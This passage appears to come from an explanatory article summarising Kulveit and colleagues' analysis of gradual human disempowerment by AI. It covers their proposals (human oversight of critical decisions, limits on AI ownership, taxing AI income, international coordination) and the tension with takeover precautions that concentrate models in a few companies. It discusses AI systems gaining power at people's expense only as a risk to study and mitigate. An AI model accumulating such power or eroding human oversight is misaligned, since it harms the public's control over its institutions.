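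A developer can retrain a dangerous system or switch it off, but this would do little about gradual disempowerment, because customers would move to another company's model. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting what AI systems may own, taxing the income they generate and making democratic institutions faster and stronger. They call for international coordination, since a country that adopted these measures alone could lose out to others. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more profit a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it. They also say that nobody has a convincing plan for stopping the process altogether.

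Some precautions against a takeover could make gradual disempowerment worse. If only a few closely watched companies may run the strongest models, a government can shut down a dangerous model quickly. But everyone else then depends on those companies and that government, and Kulveit and colleagues want to avoid that dependence.
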